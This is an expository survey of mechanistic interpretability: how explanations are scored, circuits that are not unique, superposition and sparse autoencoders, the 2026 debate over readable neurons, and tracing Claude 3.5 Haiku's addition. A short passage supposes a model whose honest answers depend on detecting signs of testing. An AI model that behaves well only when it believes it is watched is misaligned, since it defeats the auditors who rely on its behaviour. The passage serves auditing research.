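The baseline is the loss after an intervention meant to destroy the relevant computation completely. An explanation that does no better than the baseline scores 0%, and one that does as well as the model scores 100%.

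The choice of baseline can greatly change an explanation's score. In an invented example, a language model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 4.6 when researchers keep only the parts that their explanation covers. As a baseline, they set a whole layer to zero, which raises the loss to 11.0, about as bad as guessing at random among 50,000 tokens. The explanation recovers (11.0 − 4.6) / (11.0 − 3.0) = 80% of the loss, a high score that a less damaging baseline would lower.

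Suppose that a simple table of which token tends to follow which has a loss of 5.0. Measured against the same wrecked model, the table would recover 75% without describing anything else the model does. With the table as the baseline, the explanation recovers only (5.0 − 4.6) / (5.0 − 3.0) = 20%. A rise in loss from 3.0 to 4.6 also means the typical probability of the correct token falls to about a fifth of its original value. The percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the three losses used to calculate it.

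### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even if researchers agreed on a test and a baseline, more than one explanation could pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could check nearly every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and to output 1 if either holds. Both methods always give the right output, but they use different intermediate steps.

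They first ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they counted the ways to assign a logical operation to every neuron that were consistent with its activations, and found about 536 on average, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network where swaps gave an accuracy of 1. Both algorithms passed, at a total of 159 different places.

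Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method. The circuit-first method never gave exactly one interpretation for a network, and the algorithm-first method did so for less than 2% of networks. The counts fell as networks were trained to compute more functions at once, at least up to four, perhaps because each function then had less spare capacity. A network that tells handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

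These numbers probably overstate the problem for larger models. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so an explanation has to account for very little. The circuit search also required only that a circuit produce the correct output. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would probably have ruled out many of the 85 circuits, because the network still works when some of them are removed. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to justify whatever an explanation leaves out. They accept that large language models may behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should show why.

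### The clock and the pizza

This problem arose in a disagreement over how networks do modular addition. Nanda and colleagues had found an algorithm that adds numbers by rotation, as the hand of a clock does. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named it the "clock" in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and argued that some used a different algorithm, the "pizza".

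The pizza algorithm also places each number on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoints of 10 and 2 and of 11 and 1 lie straight up from the centre, towards 12, while the midpoint of 8 and 4 lies straight down, towards 6. All three pairs add up to 12, and all three midpoints lie on the vertical line through the centre. Every other sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to, that is, which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

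The method breaks down when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoints of 9 and 3 and of 10 and 4 are both the centre of the clock, although the sums are different. In the notation used earlier for the rotation algorithm, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza algorithm's score shrinks to zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. A network can compensate for this by using several circles, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

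Zhong and colleagues tested for this difference by comparing a standard transformer with one whose attention they had fixed so that it always weighted both numbers equally. In the network with fixed attention, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. When they isolated one circle in this network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. The standard transformer showed much less dependence on a − b, so they classified it as a clock. They could move networks from one type to the other by gradually changing the strength of attention. Both types were perfectly accurate, so comparing their accuracy could not have distinguished them. Only about a third of the accurate one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and the rest used methods the researchers had not worked out.

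Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) have since challenged this classification in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one classified as a clock and the other as a pizza, then grouped the neurons by frequency and examined each group as a whole. In both networks, the totals feeding into these neurons formed a filled disc, which is what midpoints would produce. A clock should have produced only the rim. Both networks were also most active when a and b were close together, which was supposed to be a distinctive sign of the pizza. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training.

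*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by largely the same team, describes both types more abstractly. It compares them to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the team's account, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the network picks the candidate that all the groups share. They regard the clock and the pizza as two ways of carrying out this algorithm.

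Part of this dispute is about facts. Researchers can measure whether activations form a disc or a rim, and the measurements are evidence against the clock as an explanation of these neurons. Deleting frequencies, as Nanda and colleagues did, could not have settled this, because both algorithms use one circle per frequency. The rest is about how much detail an algorithm includes. The two networks that Zhong and colleagues compared differ in how their scores depend on a − b, and a description general enough to cover both cannot predict that difference.

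### When the map does all the work

The most general result about non-uniqueness concerns the maps used in swap tests. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if these maps can be as complicated as researchers like, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
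- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that most real networks come close to meeting these conditions.

Because every input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them, as a lookup table would. It can then work out the value of each variable in the algorithm and store the values in separate slots. After a swap, the map translates the new combination of values back into activations that make the rest of the network give the required answer. The explanation passes the swap test perfectly, even though the map has done the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

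They also found such maps in practice. They used the GPT-2 task with Pythia, a family of language models, and tested the "order" algorithm from the example above. With a neural network as the map, accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights, which could not do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task. The maps worked on sentences they had not been trained on but failed when the names were also new, which suggests that they had partly memorised the names.

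Philosophers had argued about a similar problem decades earlier. Hilary Putnam claimed in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed set of states. A machine might go through the states A, B, A, B. A rock also changes from moment to moment, so it passes through four distinct physical states in the same time. If we label the first and third of these "A" and the second and fourth "B", the rock has gone through the same sequence. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it had the right structure. He concluded that computation depends on an observer's interpretation and is not a physical property of the system.

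David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a physical system implements a machine only if it would also have followed the machine's rules from a different state or with a different input. Putnam's labels for the rock don't cover those cases. Because a rock with a clock and a dial attached could meet this requirement for simple machines that take no input, Chalmers also required the machine's state to have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system.

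Swap tests already meet the first of these requirements, because they check what a network would do if a variable had a different value. The theorem shows that such checks are not enough when the map is unrestricted. The map then creates the separate slots that hold the variables, and these need not correspond to separate parts of the network. If each variable must correspond to its own set of neurons, as Chalmers's second requirement suggests, the theorem no longer guarantees a match. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, maps restricted in this way generally scored worst. But this restriction would also exclude real variables that a network spreads over many neurons.

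### Choosing among explanations that pass

Researchers can respond by restricting the maps. Most already allow only linear maps, such as rotations, on the theory that networks store features as directions in the space of activations. Some evidence supports this choice. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the linear map's accuracy rose as the model learned the task during training, whereas a complicated map scored almost perfectly from the start. The linear map therefore seems to measure something about the model. But it sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map itself had learned part of the task. Other studies have found features that networks do not store linearly, and linear maps could miss them. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of maps a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to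 allow.

Researchers can run two checks on any map they choose. They can repeat the test on a copy of the network with random weights, where a high score would show that the score comes from the map and not from anything the network learned. They can also test the map on kinds of input absent from its training, such as new names. More than one explanation could still pass both checks, but together they would rule out many that pass only because of the map.

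Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation. This works best if the complexity of the map counts too, because a map that contains a lookup table takes as long to describe as the table. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can settle the matter, and question rejecting an explanation just because a completely different one has one fewer component. In their experiments, preferring simpler explanations did not narrow the candidates to one. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are small models trained to read information from activations, and never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

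The last option is to accept several explanations if they predict equally well. Physicists do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If all the explanations of an XOR network agree about its output on every input, it may not matter which one an engineer uses. The choice matters more when the explanations agree only on the cases researchers have tested. Suppose two explanations of a language model's honest answers both pass, but only one makes the honesty depend on a component that detects signs of testing. They predict different behaviour once those signs are gone, so an auditor would need an experiment to tell them apart before relying on either.

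## The parts of an explanation: neurons, features or something else

Explaining a network's algorithm requires identifying the parts that run it. Wang and colleagues used attention heads to explain how GPT-2 picks a name, but most of the weights in a large language model are in its MLP layers, where the obvious parts are neurons. For several years most researchers thought neurons were a poor choice because so many of them respond to unrelated things. They trained second networks to find better parts, but those parts turned out to have serious problems too. In 2026 several groups argued that neurons were easier to understand than the field had assumed.

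### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and car fronts. In a small language model, researchers at Anthropic found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A circuit made of such neurons is hard to follow, because each connection could have any of several functions.

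According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because text has far more properties worth tracking than a layer has neurons. Any one passage has only a few of these properties, so a network could represent each property as a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations, with the directions overlapping slightly.

A network that has only two numbers for recording five properties of a text can place the properties 72° apart on a circle and record each one as the coordinates of its point.

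| Property | Angle | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Legal language | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| DNA sequence | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Poetry | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Computer code | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To check for a property, the network multiplies the two recorded numbers by that property's coordinates and adds the results. For an English contract, the reading for legal language is 0.31² + 0.95², or about 1. The readings for French and DNA, the neighbours of legal language on the circle, are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and treats negative results as zero, only the reading for legal language stays above zero. This also works for a French contract, where the readings for French and legal language are both 1.31 and the others are negative.

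For a French article that quotes a DNA sequence, however, the two points add up to (0.19, 0.59), which gives readings of 0.19 for French, 0.19 for DNA and 0.62 for legal language. The network would detect legal language, which the article doesn't contain, and miss both French and DNA. Superposition therefore works well only if properties that interfere badly rarely occur together. Superposition also makes the individual numbers polysemantic. The first number, for example, is positive for French, legal language and code.

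Interference is much weaker when vectors have more entries. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. In n dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n. The residual stream of GPT-3 has 12,288 entries, so the typical overlap there is 0.009. At most 12,288 directions can all be exactly perpendicular to one another, but many more fit if small overlaps are allowed. The chance that a random pair has a cosine above ε in absolute value is at most 2e^(−nε²/2), so at least e^(nε²/4) directions can fit without any pair exceeding ε. For ε = 0.1, which allows angles up to about 6° away from perpendicular, this is about 20 trillion directions.

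A network could use far fewer than 20 trillion directions at once. If 100 other properties are present, each with a random overlap of about 0.009 with the direction being read, they add noise of about 0.09 to a reading that should be 1. With 10,000 others, the noise is about 0.9, which makes the reading nearly useless.

Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. Suppose a network with two neurons represents two properties, in perpendicular directions that each lie halfway between the neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both properties, even though the network represents no more properties than it has neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this as one of three ways to have polysemantic neurons without superposition. In the other two, the network represents features non-linearly or combines information without having separate features.

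### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the right explanation, researchers need to recover the directions before they can study a circuit. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of features. Let x be the list of activations at one place in the model. The autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

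x̂ = Df + c

The first line is the encoder. It produces one number for each item in the dictionary, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. D is the dictionary itself, with one direction per item, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x by adding up the active directions. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared term measures the reconstruction error. The rest penalises the total activity of the m dictionary items, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. A larger λ gives fewer active items and a worse reconstruction.

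The circle of five properties shows why this might work. An English contract has activations (0.31, 0.95). A dictionary with only the two original axes would rebuild them with a total activity of 0.31 + 0.95 = 1.26. A dictionary with a direction for legal language needs an activity of only 1, so its penalty is smaller. The autoencoder gets no labels, so researchers find out what a dictionary item means, if anything, by looking at the texts that activate it.

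In 2023 researchers at Anthropic used this method to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal text and Hebrew. In 2024 Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million items on GPT-4. That July Olah wrote in an Anthropic update that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important open problem. By the time he wrote this, he had listed the next five hurdles.

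### Lost performance, measured in training compute

Autoencoders do not reconstruct activations perfectly, and the part they miss may matter. Researchers test this by replacing a model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how well the model still predicts text. Papers usually reported the results as loss recovered, which gave high percentages. Interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq (2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) argued that these percentages gave a false sense of how good the reconstructions were. He proposed reporting instead how much computing power it would take to train a new model that predicts text as well as the model using the reconstruction.

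The conversion relies on scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as training compute grows. The Chinchilla law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, works out to roughly

loss = 1.69 + k / C^0.15

where C is the compute, k is a constant and 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that no amount of training can remove. Each tenfold cut in compute multiplies the part above 1.69 by about 1.4. The table applies this to an invented model with a loss of 2.00. For loss recovered, the baseline is again 11.0.

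| Loss with the reconstruction inserted | Loss recovered | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.13 | 98.6% | 10% |
| 2.31 | 96.6% | 1% |
| 2.92 | 89.7% | 0.01% |

The best published result that Bushnaq knew of was OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4, which reduced the model's performance to about that of one trained with a tenth of the compute. He guessed that for most other autoencoders the fraction was between a tenth and a hundredth, or worse. These figures are for one autoencoder at one layer, but tracing a circuit through the model requires autoencoders at several layers at once. Leo Gao of OpenAI and Neel Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed with the criticism, though Nanda pointed out that it is hard to find the right scaling curve for a given model and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

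An autoencoder can get a low score even if the features it finds are real, because it might capture the common features well and miss many rare ones. It would then be good enough for some purposes, but not for checking that a model has no hidden mechanism of a given kind.

### Unstable features and disappointing results

Autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features if their random starting weights differ. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the known failures of the method, and it counts against researchers' hope that a dictionary would list the features a model really uses. They also list splitting, in which a single feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, one feature for legal language might become separate features for contracts, statutes and court opinions. A related failure is absorption,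 in which a general feature stops responding to some cases because a more specific feature responds to them instead. If the legal language feature stopped responding to contracts, its label would be wrong, but its top examples would not show the error.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, also point out that autoencoders and several other methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions using the standard statistics of the time. A random network still preserves some of the structure of its input, so features that match topics in the text are weak evidence of what a network has learned.

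Some basic comparisons also came late. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) noted in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* that nobody had quantitatively compared how autoencoder features and ordinary neurons respond to different concepts.

In early 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used in training. Detectors that used autoencoder features did worse than a linear probe, which learns a weighted sum of the raw activations from labelled examples. Because the test only involved finding something researchers had already chosen to look for, autoencoders might still help find things nobody had thought to label. The team nevertheless cut back its work on them. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December,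 describes a wider move away from ambitious reverse engineering towards directly useful problems.

### Replacing a layer, or taking the weights apart

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model but not how the model computes them. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, again with a few active features at a time. It can therefore replace the layer, which lets researchers trace how features in one layer influence those in the next.

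Even perfect features would not make these connections easy to read. All features pass through the same residual stream, so the model's weights connect many unrelated pairs. On the circle of five properties, a part that writes "French" and a later part that reads "legal language" have a connection of 0.31, whether or not French is relevant to law. Turner, Wu and Batson call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026). Anthropic had earlier observed that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens, because the features they joined were never active together. A person reading the weights alone could easily mistake these connections for part of the algorithm.

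Bushnaq has a more basic objection to dictionaries of features, based on a hypothetical model with directions for a thousand animals, all lying in a space of fifty attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits look up facts about elephants, and others use size, whether of animals, houses or economies. If a dictionary lists the animals, a circuit that reads size appears to have a thousand small connections. If it lists the attributes, a circuit that stores a fact about elephants connects to all fifty. Listing both doesn't help, because either set alone already adds up to the whole activation. A commenter replied that the attributes are the real units, since this model can't represent an elephant separately from its attributes. Bushnaq answered that some circuits still read the elephant direction specifically, and that nobody would recognise them in a diagram made of attributes.

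Bushnaq proposes decomposing the weights before looking for features. A table of weights can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each reading one direction and writing one direction. Researchers train the pieces so that they add up to the original weights, while only a few matter on any one input. They then group the pieces into mechanisms and infer the features from what each mechanism reads and writes. In May 2026 Bushnaq announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which applied this approach to a language model.

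The best way to group the pieces is still unsettled. Mayner found in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* that grouping pieces that tend to be active together worked better than using the gradients of the model's output, the method he had predicted would work best. The language model he used had 67 million weights, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3.

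### Curved shapes

Dictionaries and linear probes assume that a feature is a direction and that a larger activation means more of the same thing. But a single direction cannot capture the shape of some concepts. Language models represent the days of the week as a ring, with Sunday next to Monday, and the network that learned modular addition placed numbers on circles. An autoencoder might represent the ring of days with a separate feature for each day, in which case the dictionary would not show that the days come in order.

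*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that adding more of a direction can change its effect rather than strengthen it. Hewitt trained a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it. He also trained two directions that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. These results show that a test at one strength may not predict the effect at another, but not that a model's own features behave this way, because Hewitt trained the directions to have these effects. He accepts that networks contain a surprising amount of linear structure, but advises researchers not to build their intuitions on it.

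### The case for neurons

Researchers had continued to study neurons throughout this period. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that descriptions based on MLP neurons could be as sparse as those based on autoencoder features. They used neurons to trace circuits without training a second network. This removed one of the main practical reasons for using an autoencoder.

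The debate intensified in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped write *Zoom In*, the essay that introduced much of that evidence. He calls the new essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

*Zoom In* described a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread out among dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, and that he knows of no other published example. He thinks the neuron that fires for cat faces and car fronts responds to a V shape they share.

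He also retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. He judges that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks superimpose features because they have too few neurons, the small ones should have had more neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is good evidence against the standard explanation of that network, though it depends on one researcher's view of what counts as a single category.

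Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to additional, related inputs during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and finally also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might take "iy" and "do it yourself" to be an arbitrary mixture.

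For language models, Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Neurons in newer models can have negative as well as positive activations, and he counts each sign as a separate pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

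The 90% is the share of poles that have a recognisable main function. This share depends on what counts as one function and which activations researchers consider weak enough to ignore. One neuron, for example, responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata warns against treating the 90% as precise. The figure also does not measure how well anyone understands what the neurons do together. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, so the 2% to 4% of poles that remain unexplained still number between 65,000 and 130,000.

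Other researchers have reached partly similar conclusions by examining what neurons output instead of what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the open model Llama 3.1 that is active on two seemingly unrelated kinds of question, about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds the token "John". In the cases sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

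*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests how readable neurons and superposition could both exist. Linsefors thinks the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP layers do, and that superposition in both would create too much interference. Decomposing a model's weights also found fewer active pieces than the model has MLP neurons, which would be surprising if the neurons represented many extra features.

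### What Goodfire's measurements mean

Goodfire published more detailed tests in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, leaving 320 of 4,096 in each layer. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

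A reader could therefore ignore most neurons on any one token and still account for most of the model's predictions. The ignored neurons aren't useless, because a different set is weak on each token. The 2.9% rise in loss looks larger when measured in compute. If the loss started at 2.00, it would rise to 2.06, which under the scaling law above is about the loss of a model trained with a third of the compute. This is still better than the published figures for autoencoders, especially as the researchers removed activations in every layer at once. But they left attention untouched, along with one expert per layer that is active on every token.

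inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted the neurons in that extra expert and found that the model had kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all of them together brought the share down to 12% for the same rise in loss. The same study tested 23 open models from 270 million to 35 billion weights. In every family of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

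| Model family | Sizes compared (number of weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire also used AI agents to write a description of each neuron it studied, and tested the descriptions in several ways. One neuron, for example, fires on the percent sign in "the 1%" when a text is about inequality of wealth. In the detection test, a separate model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the passages that didn't activate the neuron were random text. This shows that the descriptions are about the right subject, but it is a weaker test of whether they are exact, because random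 text would seldom include a near miss such as "1% milk".

Suppose also that a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and that the judge is wrong 5% of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. In a thousand passages, the judge would raise about 50 false alarms and usually find the one real case. If an auditor relied on the description to find rare behaviour, about 98% of the flagged passages would be false alarms.

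The simulation test is harder. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced it with activations predicted token by token from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. In another test, agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something about the neurons beyond the examples used to write them.

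Readable neurons may not be the best choice for every task. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The choice of test texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire's results are based on and suggests trying gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to get round its safeguards. Descriptions that work on ordinary text could fail on the inputs where a model behaves dangerously.

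### "Most neurons are readable" and "almost nothing is understood"

Several researchers objected to Cammarata's essay when it appeared. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports three replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he also thinks that it uses the word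 "readable" too loosely.

Potts and Hilton replied before Goodfire published its detailed tests. Given those tests, "a hunch" is too harsh a description of the claim about single neurons, but Potts and Hilton's broader complaint still stands. Cammarata himself said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be defended, because the first is the share of neurons with a recognisable job and the second is an estimate of how much of the model's whole computation anyone can explain. Engineers know what every transistor in the chip that ran *Donkey Kong* does, but a list of transistors would not explain how the chip adds two numbers. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons to predict a token nearly as well as usual. Describing each neuron in 30 words would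 take about 8.6 million words for one token, and would still not explain how the neurons work together to produce it.

The two figures may also differ because people score partial understanding differently. In the table of training compute above, a reconstruction that recovers 89.7% of the loss is only as good as a model trained with 0.01% of the compute. Hilton may not have had this calculation in mind, and the field has no agreed way to measure what share of a model people understand. Goodfire's 73% comes from replacing single neurons, so it does not show how quickly errors would build up over a whole model. A useful experiment would be to replace all the neurons' activations at once with those predicted from their descriptions, then convert the resulting loss into training compute.

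## Explaining one act: tracing a single output through a model

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published explanations of individual answers given by Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models. For example, they asked it to add 36 and 59 and traced the computation from the tokens of the prompt to the answer, "95". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to a range of behaviours. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram that shows, for one prompt, which features influenced other features and the output.

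### A stand-in for the model

The researchers begin by training a replacement model, a more readable stand-in for parts of the original. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, had already traced circuits with transcoders that each stand in for a single MLP layer. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The stand-in for the third layer's MLP output, for example, is

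ŷ₃ = D₁₃f₁ + D₂₃f₂ + D₃₃f₃

where f₁ lists the activations of the features that read at layer 1, and D₁₃ holds the weights with which they write to layer 3. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both reconstruction errors and active features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

Replacing all the MLPs with these approximations gives a model that runs by itself, but errors in early layers feed into later ones. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a smaller research model with 18 layers and found that the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so easy predictions did not inflate the figure. They give no such percentage for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the average error in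 reconstructing its MLP outputs was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the smaller model.

A stand-in that matches the original model's output only half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers adapt it to the prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's output and its approximation, and add that difference back as a constant called the error term. They also fix the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at the values they had on that prompt. The adapted version gives exactly the same output as the original. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

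### From millions of connections to a diagram

With attention and rescaling fixed, each feature affects later ones in proportion to its activation:

influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

If a feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to a later feature is 1.5, it contributes 3 to the later feature's input. The rest of that input comes from other features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. The later feature is active if the total exceeds a threshold.

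Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the influences on each node and convert them into shares that add up to 1. If A is the table of all these shares, A² gives the influence along paths of two steps, A³ along paths of three, and

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence along paths of every length (I is the identity matrix). They then keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and all but one in 500 connections, but hundreds of nodes can remain.

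A person then groups features that play the same role on this prompt. When the 18-layer model completed the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked well enough for all their examples.

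So far the graph describes only the stand-in. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before making these measurements. They rely most on changes in the model's output, because their intervention method guarantees some of the agreement between features.

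### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Sums are a good test case because researchers can check a feature on every relevant input. Ameisen and colleagues recorded which of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 activated each feature. Some features responded to numbers of roughly a certain size, others to numbers with a certain last digit.

In the graph for 36 + 59, these features form parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another works out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for "the sum ends in 5". A third, of intermediate precision, also helps estimate the size.

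The model then combines the results. The numbers ending in 5 closest to 92 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away. An estimate within 5 of the true sum is therefore precise enough to pick out the answer without carrying a 1 from the units to the tens.

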